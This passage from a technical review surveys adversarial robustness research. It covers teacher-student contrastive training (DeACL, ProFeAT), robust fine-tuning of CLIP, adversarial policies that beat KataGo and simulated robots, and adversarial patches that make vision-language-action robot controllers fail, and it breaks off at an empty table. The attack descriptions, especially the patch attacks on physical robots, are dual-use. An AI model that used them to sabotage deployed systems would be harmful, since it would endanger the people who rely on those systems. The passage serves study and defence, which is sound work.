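Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its other view and 0.1 to each of two other images. With $\tau = 0.5$, the correct match gets a probability of 0.71. If a perturbation lowers the first similarity to 0.3 and raises one of the others to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.32 and the wrong image becomes the best match. Matching views is an imperfect substitute for using labels, because the loss also pushes apart two different photographs of dogs, which would share a label.

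Two groups published versions of this method in 2020. RoCL, by Kim and colleagues, perturbs one view to move its embedding away from the other's, then trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to the perturbed view and both clean ones. ACL, by Jiang and colleagues, combines ordinary contrastive learning with a second stream in which the attacker perturbs both views. AdvCL, published in 2021, adds a view that keeps only fine detail and takes guidance from an encoder trained on ImageNet.

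Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, compared these methods with their own, DeACL, on CIFAR-10. The encoder was always a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They froze it, trained a linear classifier on clean labelled images, and attacked the two together with a budget of 8/255. The last two rows of the table come from Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*:

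| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% |
| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% |
| DynACL (2023) | 77.41% | – | 45.04% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 83.74% | 49.35% | 47.60% |

PGD made RoCL look almost as robust as ACL, but AutoAttack put them 16 points apart.

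### A frozen teacher and a robust student

DeACL trains in two stages. An ordinary contrastive method called SimCLR first trains a teacher $T$ without any attacks. The teacher is then frozen, and a student $S$ learns to minimise

$$-\cos\big(S(x), T(x)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(S(x'), S(x)\big)$$

with $\lambda = 2$. The first term teaches the student to represent the image as the teacher does, and the second keeps its embedding stable under attack. Five PGD steps find the perturbed image $x'$ by pushing $S(x')$ away from $T(x)$, so the teacher's embedding does the job of a label.

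For a perturbed image, the loss keeps the student's embedding close to its own embedding of the clean image, rather than to the teacher's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried matching the teacher directly under attack, but this worked less well. Addepalli and colleagues made the same change to their own method, on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. Clean accuracy rose from 61.05% to 65.34%, but accuracy under GAMA, a gradient attack whose results are usually close to AutoAttack's, fell from 27.41% to 22.40%. One likely reason is that the teacher's embedding depends partly on details that an attacker can alter, which a student can learn to ignore if it doesn't have to match the teacher under attack.

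Training in two stages also takes much less computation. Contrastive learning needs many more passes through the data than supervised learning, and adversarial training makes each pass take several times as much computation. Doing both at once multiplies these two factors, while doing them in turn roughly adds them. With factors of 10 and 7, for example, the total is 17 times the computation of ordinary training instead of 70. Addepalli and colleagues counted the equivalent of 12,000 passes through the data for ACL and 1,700 for DeACL, including 1,000 for the teacher. Adversarial training with labels took 1,210.

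It is less clear that the teacher itself makes the student more robust than earlier encoders. RoCL and ACL used the usual settings for contrastive learning, including a very small weight decay (a penalty on large weights). When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave DeACL's second stage the same weight decay, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 34.77%, below ACL's. Adding a contrastive term to that stage lowered it to 34.18%, and using the strong image alterations of contrastive learning lowered it to 6.93%. Much of DeACL's advantage therefore seems to come from settings that suit adversarial training. DynACL, which has no frozen teacher but weakens the image alterations as training goes on, supports this explanation. It is almost exactly as robust as DeACL, though it takes seven times as many passes.

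### Letting the student differ from the teacher

With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, DeACL falls behind adversarial training with labels. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of goals, because the teacher learned to ignore crops and colour changes, while the student's features must separate classes and survive an attack. A large student can copy the teacher too closely and lose such features.

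Their method, ProFeAT, uses a part of the teacher that developers normally throw away. Contrastive methods usually place a small network, the projector $P$, after the encoder during training and apply the loss to its output. ProFeAT keeps this projector frozen and attaches it to both the teacher and the student. If

$$\ell(T,S) = -\cos\big(T(x), S(x)\big) - \beta\cos\big(S(x), S(x')\big)$$

then ProFeAT minimises

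$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(T,S) + \ell(P \circ T,\, P \circ S)\big]$$

with $\beta = 8$. The attack pushes the student's projected embedding away from the teacher's and the student's own embedding away from its clean value.

A projector lets the student match the teacher after projection while keeping a different embedding. In a simpler experiment, adding a trainable projector to the student lowered the similarity between the two networks' embeddings from 0.78 to 0.18. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 50.71% to 57.51%, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 24%.

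Addepalli and colleagues tried dividing the work completely, matching the teacher only after the projector and requiring stability only in the embedding. With $\beta = 1$, the student reached 67.34% clean accuracy but only 0.46% under attack. With $\beta = 100$, clean accuracy fell to 8.23% because the embeddings had collapsed towards a single value. No setting in between gave a useful robust encoder. Applying both terms in the embedding and after the projector solved the problem.

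Other ablations separate the sources of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, DeACL alone had 52.90% clean accuracy and 24.66% accuracy under GAMA. Adding only the projector raised these to 57.66% and 25.04%, while adding only stronger image alterations for the student gave 52.83% and 27.13%. The full method reached 61.05% and 27.41%. The projector therefore mainly improves clean accuracy, and the image alterations mainly improve robustness. These alterations differ from the ones that ruined DeACL, and the teacher still receives only mildly altered images.

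The table shows results for the larger network:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 85.50% | 51.59% | 59.87% | 25.72% |
| DeACL | 83.83% | 48.85% | 52.92% | 23.82% |
| ProFeAT | 87.62% | 51.95% | 61.08% | 26.81% |

An encoder trained without labels can thus match one trained with labels, at least on these small images. ProFeAT's advantage over DeACL depends on network size. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the same teacher, DeACL was slightly more robust (48.15% against 47.02%).

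Addepalli and colleagues also use the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. With the larger network, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 8.2 points for DeACL and 2.6 for ProFeAT, but on CIFAR-100 it was 5.2 points for ProFeAT and 2.8 for an extended version of DynACL. The CIFAR-100 result contradicts their claim that ProFeAT has a smaller gap than every earlier method in every setting. The gap is only a rough check, since AutoAttack differs from PGD in more than its ability to get past masking.

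### Fine-tuning an image-text encoder

Few developers can afford to train a large encoder such as CLIP from scratch, so recent defences fine-tune the public version. CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ that share one embedding space. To classify an image, a user embeds it along with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the user's classes.

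TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is close to ordinary adversarial training. It keeps the text encoder frozen and trains the image encoder to minimise

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x'), g(t_y))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x'), g(t_k))\big)}$$

where $t_k$ is the caption for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The caption embeddings act as the weights of a fixed classifier.

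FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f(x') - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original image encoder. The original is the frozen teacher, and the student starts as an exact copy of it. Unlike DeACL, FARE does ask the student to match the teacher under attack, because it has to work with parts that other people built for the original, including CLIP's text encoder and larger models that take CLIP's embeddings as input.

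If training succeeds, those parts need no changes. The clean image is one of the permitted inputs, so a limit $r$ on the distance in the formula holds with or without an attack. The margin bound then covers any linear classifier built for the original embeddings. However, FARE doesn't guarantee any particular $r$, because PGD only approximates the maximum.

The attacks used in training differ too. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured how each one changes CLIP's embeddings of 10,000 ImageNet images. FARE's attack lowered the average similarity to the clean image to 0.27, while TeCoA's lowered it to 0.60. But TeCoA's attack lowered the similarity to the correct class's caption more, from 0.285 to 0.120, compared with 0.170 for FARE's. An encoder trained against FARE's attack therefore has to resist large embedding changes that may not affect classification,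 and is trained less against the changes that do.

### Retests with AutoAttack

Two groups have since retested these methods. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trained and tested a smaller CLIP model with a budget of 1/255 and averaged its accuracy over 14 datasets. Waseda and colleagues used a version that divides images into smaller patches, a budget of 4/255 and 16 datasets, with 1,000 images from each for AutoAttack. Each group's own method is included in the table. All the others learned from ImageNet, and none of the averages includes ImageNet itself:

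| Method | Clean, trained at 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Clean, trained at 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% | – | – |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 43.1% | 23.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% | 51.1% | 10.3% |
| AdvFLYP | 55.84% | 37.74% | – | – |
| QT-AFT | – | – | 51.6% | 25.8% |

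At the smaller budget, FARE loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy, compared with 10.7 for TeCoA, but FARE is 11 points less robust. This resembles the trade-off that Addepalli and colleagues found when they trained a student to match its teacher under attack.

At the larger budget, FARE appears slightly more robust than TeCoA, but only because of PCAM, a dataset of medical images in two classes. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack, which is what a classifier would score if it gave almost every image the same answer. Without PCAM, TeCoA averages 21.8% under attack and FARE averages 20.7%. Averaging over tasks can therefore raise a model's robustness score for stability that is as useless as a constant encoder's.

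PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR both build on TeCoA. PMG-AFT adds a penalty for predictions that differ from the original CLIP's, while TGA-ZSR adds a loss based on the parts of the image that match the class's caption. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR had 37.93% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 38.24% under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. It was therefore about as vulnerable as the original CLIP, although the results from the first two attacks, both standard, had suggested it was one of the best defences.

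The protection also depends on the perturbation budget. Xing and colleagues used larger perturbations to attack encoders trained at 1/255. AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255, while TeCoA's fell from 32.17% to 2.49%. Training at 4/255 improves robustness at that budget but reduces clean accuracy further.

### Captions, web images and combined encoders

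A class name describes little of what is in a photograph, and defences trained on class names tend to work best on the classes used in training. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA's accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 32.8%, compared with 20.0% for FARE. Several newer methods try to use richer guidance than class names.

QT-AFT, by Waseda and colleagues, keeps FARE's loss and adds a contrastive loss between each perturbed image and a caption of about 50 words written by another model. Captions raised average accuracy under attack from FARE's 22.4% to 25.8%, while using class names instead raised it to only 23.3%. Shuffling the caption words lowered accuracy to 24.0%, which the researchers take as evidence that word order matters. But captions reduced to a list of nouns still gave 25.6%, so the evidence that sentence structure matters is weak.

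With a larger CLIP model, QT-AFT had a slightly lower average under attack than FARE, 24.7% to 25.5%. The reversal again comes from PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% with and without an attack. Over the other eleven datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% under attack and FARE 23.5%.

AdvFLYP also replaces the labelled images, using a million captioned images that Xing and colleagues collected from the web. They fine-tuned CLIP on these images with its original contrastive loss, perturbing all the images in a batch together to raise that loss. The resulting model's accuracy under PGD was lower than PMG-AFT's on ImageNet (31.15% against 39.42%) but slightly higher on each of four datasets of unusual ImageNet-style pictures. PMG-AFT was also more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, which suggests that it had partly fitted to that dataset.

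Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, changed the captions used by the attack. They took perturbed images from six animal classes that all matched the standard caption less well than the originals did. When they compared the images with richer descriptions of the animals instead, only 64.8% of the perturbations lowered the similarity. Their method, SAFT, therefore looks for the perturbation that minimises the average similarity to several descriptions $t_1, \ldots, t_K$ of the correct class:

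$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter keeps the five closest to the class name. Under 100-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.35% accuracy over 15 datasets, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR. The gap was smaller under AutoAttack, at 30.06% against 28.89%. Clean accuracy was about 55% for both.

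These AutoAttack figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.07% that Xing and colleagues found for TGA-ZSR. The SAFT experiments used different training data, a smaller version of ImageNet, but that may not explain such a large gap. In the SAFT experiments on that dataset, TGA-ZSR also scored 48.95% under AutoAttack and 47.87% under PGD, which is odd because AutoAttack should do at least as much damage. SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss by default, so it needs an independent retest before anyone relies on it.

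Another approach trains a TeCoA-style and a FARE-style encoder side by side. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, combine their weights after every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\theta + (1-\beta)\big[\gamma\,\theta_{\text{TeCoA}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{FARE}}\big]$$

Averaging the weights of two networks works poorly if those weights are far apart. Each encoder therefore also learns to agree with the other on clean images, one by matching embeddings and the other by matching similarities to the captions. Nguyen and colleagues report that the combined encoder outperforms either type trained alone. Their proof that the extra losses bring the two encoders closer holds only while the encoders are still close.

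An attacker can also change the text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder, allowing the attacker to change one character. Their attack, LEAF, tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there. On AG-News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3%.

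The training attack must not turn one word into another, because the student would then learn to give two different words the same embedding. Fine-tuning the text encoder without this restriction lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 74.7% to 65.5%, while fine-tuning with it lowered it only slightly.

### Removing the teacher or the attack

Papernot and colleagues said that extending defensive distillation beyond classifiers would require a substitute for probability vectors. An embedding seems a natural candidate because it exists without labels, it reflects which images resemble each other, and a loss based on cosine similarity does not saturate as a softmax does. The encoder trials suggest that the targets mainly keep the embedding useful and that the protection comes from searching for perturbations during training, whereas defensive distillation was supposed to protect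 the student through the targets themselves.

The teachers in DeACL and ProFeAT are evidence for this, because they have almost no robustness to pass on. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the teacher's accuracy under attack was 0%. Training the teacher for longer raised the student's clean accuracy from 49.37% to 61.05% and its accuracy under attack from 20.86% to 27.41%. The gain under attack came mostly from the higher clean accuracy, since the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy rose only from 42% to 45%.

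Training without a teacher, but still on attacked images, keeps most of the robustness. ACL and DynACL have no frozen teacher and still reach 39% and 45% under AutoAttack. AdvFLYP offers a more controlled comparison, because Xing and colleagues trained it with and without a term that keeps each perturbed image's embedding close to both the clean image's embedding and the original encoder's output. The term raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 34.94% to 35.01%. A similar term applied to the predicted matches between images and captions raised accuracy under attack to 37.40%, so some kinds of guidance do add robustness.

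Removing the attack and keeping the teacher does much more damage, though the evidence is less direct. In *Feature Distillation With Guided Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) distilled a robust CIFAR-10 teacher, with 45.75% accuracy under PGD, into three smaller students. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images had 0.08% to 5.46% accuracy under attack. Matching its probabilities on perturbed images, using the method of Goldblum and colleagues, raised this to between 45.65% and 48.1%. Matching its embeddings, with perturbed images in the training set, gave 36.05% to 44.64%. Training on perturbed images therefore mattered far more than the choice between embeddings and probabilities.

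However, clean images were enough with another teacher, whose students kept 34% to 40%. Bai and colleagues also used labels to choose and weight their training pairs, tested only against PGD, and did not report results for students trained to match embeddings on clean images alone.

The LEAF experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the attack's search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept the same embedding targets and varied only the number of changes the attack tried. Training with one random change per sentence improved accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and training with a search over 50 candidates at each stage improved it by 18.7. Random changes achieved even about half the gain because a single typo already alters a short text substantially. Random noise of the permitted size is much less useful for training an image encoder, as Goodfellow and colleagues found when they trained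 classifiers on it.

### When users train the encoder further

Most of these results use a frozen encoder with a linear classifier. A more complex classifier can reduce robustness. With the same ProFeAT encoder on CIFAR-10, replacing the one-layer classifier with a two-layer one raised clean accuracy from 87.44% to 89.37% but lowered accuracy under the GAMA attack from 52.24% to 50.00%. The extra layer was trained only on clean images, and nothing in its training limited how much its output could change when the embedding changed slightly.

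Robustness also carries over only partly to new images. Addepalli and colleagues trained the larger network on CIFAR-100, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier for STL-10. Under AutoAttack, the two methods that train without labels, ProFeAT and DeACL, scored 19.46% and 13.49%, while adversarial training with labels scored 11.26%. Training with labels gave a clean accuracy one point higher than ProFeAT's.

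The choice of pretraining matters much less if the whole encoder is then fine-tuned with adversarial training and labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RoCL and DeACL were 22 points apart under AutoAttack when the encoders were frozen. After adversarial fine-tuning, they reached 47.88% and 50.39% respectively. Adversarial training with labels but no such pretraining reached 46.19%, so DeACL pretraining still helped.

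Fine-tuning on clean images removed most of the protection of one encoder that Nern and colleagues tested. Addepalli and colleagues found an even larger loss when they fine-tuned all of a CIFAR-100 network on clean images after adversarial training with labels. Its accuracy under the GAMA attack fell from 26.36% to about zero. They also froze an ordinary encoder and trained only the linear classifier on perturbed images, but accuracy under attack stayed at 0%.

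## Tests on systems in use: Go programs and robot controllers

Most of the attacks described so far alter a model's inputs directly. An attacker of a system in use often can't do that, but may be able to act in the same environment. For example, a pedestrian can't edit a self-driving car's camera feed but can step into the road. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this kind of attack in two-player games in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). An adversarial policy is an opponent that takes only legal actions and is trained to make one particular agent fail.

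### Winning by legal moves

The attacker freezes the target agent, or victim, and trains against it by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues later trained their observation attackers the same way, but here the attacker's actions are ordinary moves in the game.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

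To find out why, the researchers altered the runner's observations so that the blocker always appeared to be in its starting position. The blinded runner beat the same adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse against an ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. The adversary had therefore won by influencing what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone does not explain the adversary's success.

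The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

A perturbation budget cannot describe this threat, because the runner's observations were accurate and the blocker could take any pose its joints allowed. A certificate that covers all observations within $\varepsilon$ of the true state gives no protection when the true state causes the failure.

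Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. It won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining may have removed the original weakness and left another.

These games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The method's results are harder to interpret in games that are not zero-sum. In one game from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), players earn rewards by collecting coins. An adversarial policy reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting any, which is not evidence of weaknesses in the victims.

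### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The humanoid agents were not especially skilled, so stronger agents might have been harder to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had exploited the weaknesses described in the paper. KataGo was therefore a harder test than an agent trained for the experiment.

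KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then plays out promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches per move. During training, KataGo plays against itself and the network learns to reproduce the moves the search selects. This resembles policy distillation with the search as the teacher, although the purpose is stronger play.

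Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own turns. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to generate the opponent's replies, whereas an ordinary search would assume that the opponent chooses moves as the adversary does. The attacker must therefore be able to run the network on any position, but does not need its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so training started against early versions and moved on to later ones, then to versions with more search.

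The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass when the official scoring favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

They repeated the attack on the modified program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

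| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary beats KataGo but is a weak player. It reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It must therefore be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

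### More search, other programs and a human attacker

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but not enough to protect it. In eight of ten tested positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move at 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it found no correct move even with a billion. The adversary had also adapted to deeper search. When KataGo used 10 million visits, its last chance to avoid defeat came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with less search.

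The adversary transferred poorly to other programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though even this is remarkable for a novice-level player, because the best humans almost never beat either program. The rates were low because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its new opponents' moves.

A person can adjust to those surprises. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used the strategy against several more programs. The adversary's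 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero therefore understated that program's vulnerability, because the underlying strategy transferred better than the adversary's specific moves.

### Three defences and their new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits of search.

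Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. These attacks have no perturbation budget, so the researchers measured their difficulty by comparing the compute used to train the attacker and the victim. An attacker who copied KataGo's whole training process would use as much compute as the victim and win about half the games. An attack reveals a weakness only if it uses much less compute than that or wins with play that is otherwise poor.

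The table gives compute in days on one V100 graphics processor. Each attacker's total includes the earlier networks from which it started:

| Defence | Victim's compute | New attacker's compute | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | 1,865 (6%) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 (13%) | 4,096 | 65% |
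| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 (9%) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 (9%) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated adversarial training | 28,296 | 1,401 (5%) | 512 | 81% |
| Repeated adversarial training | 28,296 | 7,337 (26%) | 4,096 | 59% |
| Repeated adversarial training | 28,296 | 7,337 (26%) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 (467%) | 65,536 | 78% |

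Training on hand-made positions protected KataGo from the attacks it had seen, but not from larger rings with different shapes. The attacker trained with the least compute against the December 2023 version found a different weakness. It sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the repetition rule. Similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where the rule rarely matters, so the network had probably learned to ignore the rule. A deeper search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings.

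The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. It learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but new adversaries still defeated the final version. The final version was also weaker than the original KataGo, losing 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each.

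This defence did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. That attacker used 5% as much compute as the victim, but this comparison understates how well the defence worked, because most of the victim's 28,296 days of compute went into the original KataGo. The defence added only about 6,600 days, and the attacker used 21% as much. Finding attacks took 18 times as much of the added compute as training KataGo to resist them, so the defence would benefit most from ways to find varied attacks with less compute.

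The third experiment tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points, so a network made of them might judge a large ring by local patterns that work for ordinary groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The researchers estimate on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that it was just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

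The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played it, and 78% at 65,536 visits to an adversary trained further against it. Training the second adversary took more than four times the victim's compute in total, which could have produced a stronger ordinary player. But most of that compute had gone into the earlier attack on KataGo, and adapting the attack took only about 410 days. The 2.5% loss rate also suggests a weakness, since the original adversary plays at novice level and should never beat a program this strong. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the vulnerability, although a larger or better-trained transformer might do better.

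Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that a network's architecture affects how often the original adversary beats it. They trained two networks on the same human games, one with only convolutional layers and one with both convolutional and transformer layers. Both then played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and each of the three defences above had also resisted the original adversary before a new one beat it.

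The weakness probably comes at least partly from self-play. Rings are rare in games between two copies of KataGo, and the developer points out that they differ in size, in the space inside them and in how many moves each group can survive. Each adversary exploits one or two of these combinations and is not rewarded for finding the rest. If the search misjudges the same positions as the network, training on the search's results won't correct the network's mistakes.

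In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many combinations to cover by adding examples. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, describes fewer mistakes in complicated fights but reports no test against adversarial policies.

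Go was a favourable setting for defence because the rules are fixed, the list of legal moves is short and the programs under attack play far above human level. Yet an amateur can avoid these traps, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The programs' failures show that great average skill does not guarantee robustness. They cannot be used to estimate how often other systems fail, because the Go programs tested share much of their training method and may be unusually vulnerable.

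### Robot controllers built on pretrained encoders

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot". Developers usually build it from a pretrained image encoder and a language model, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. It rarely learns from rewards alone, but it combines the report's two subjects, agents and encoders. A perturbation that distorts the encoder's output can affect a whole sequence of movements, and the robot's mistakes change the images its cameras record next.

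Attackers of these controllers often use a patch, a printed pattern or small object placed in view of the camera. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested patches produced with a diffusion model on OpenVLA, a public controller, in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. When the attacker had access to the controller's weights, the failure rate was 100%. Without that access, it was 86.0% for simulated patches and 79.3% for patches designed for physical use. OpenVLA also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. Almost any unfamiliar patch causes some failures, so the adversarial pattern accounts for roughly 40 to 47 percentage points of the failure rate in attacks made without access to the weights.

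A robot with several cameras may be harder to mislead. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacked two other controllers, RDT and Pi0, with an adversarial object. When only one camera could see the object, the success rate fell by 14.3% to 18.6%. The attack worked better through the cameras on the robot's wrists than through the one above the table, probably because the wrist cameras give more useful detail for handling objects.

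Some robots instead use a vision-language model to plan, and a separate program carries out the plan. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested two attacks designed to change how such a model perceives one chosen object without affecting how it perceives the rest of the scene. They succeeded 68.8% and 64.5% of the time on 100 photographs of objects on a desk. Cruder attacks often made the model report that it could not see the objects, which a robot's operator would notice. However, the two success rates count wrong answers about photographs, and the researchers used a real robot arm mainly to illustrate the consequences.

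Physical trials are a harder test, because lighting, camera angle and the robot's own movement all change how a patch appears. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) measured task success on a real robot, with 50 trials in each condition:

| Task | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger between two bowls | 58% | 8% |

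With 50 trials per condition, chance could shift each difference by about 15 points, far less than the drops of 60 and 50 points. The attacker needed partial access to the controller and a recording of only the first part of the task. The comparison didn't include a harmless patch, so some of the drop may come from adding something unfamiliar to the scene rather than from the adversarial pattern. The tests covered only two tasks on one robot, so they don't show how the attack would work with other cameras, controllers or rooms.

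*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a physical demonstration with a robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the experimenters placed a printed patch in view, the arm moved to the position the attacker had chosen and stopped. It resumed the task when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the failure in that demonstration, but it does not give a success rate.

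These figures are all from undefended controllers. A natural defence would be to replace the image encoder with one trained to resist perturbations, as FARE does for CLIP. But FARE trains the encoder against small changes to every pixel, whereas a patch makes large changes to a few. If a patch covers 1% of a 224 by 224 colour image and changes the values there by a typical 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has a Euclidean size of about 12, more than 20 times the best average radius that Xia and colleagues certified. If the developer then trains the encoder on ordinary robot data, it may lose even its resistance to small perturbations, as happened when Nern and colleagues fine-tuned one of their encoders on clean images. A useful test would therefore attack the finished controller with patches optimised against the defence, include harmless patches for comparison, and count completed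 tasks on a physical robot.

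## Surveys and benchmarks: the obstacles researchers name and how comparable their results are

Several groups have reviewed the attacks on reinforcement learning agents and listed the problems that remain. An early review came from Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*. Ilahi and colleagues followed in 2020, Schott and colleagues in 2024 and Wu and colleagues in October 2025. Their lists overlap only in part:

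| Review | Open problems and research directions |
|---|---|
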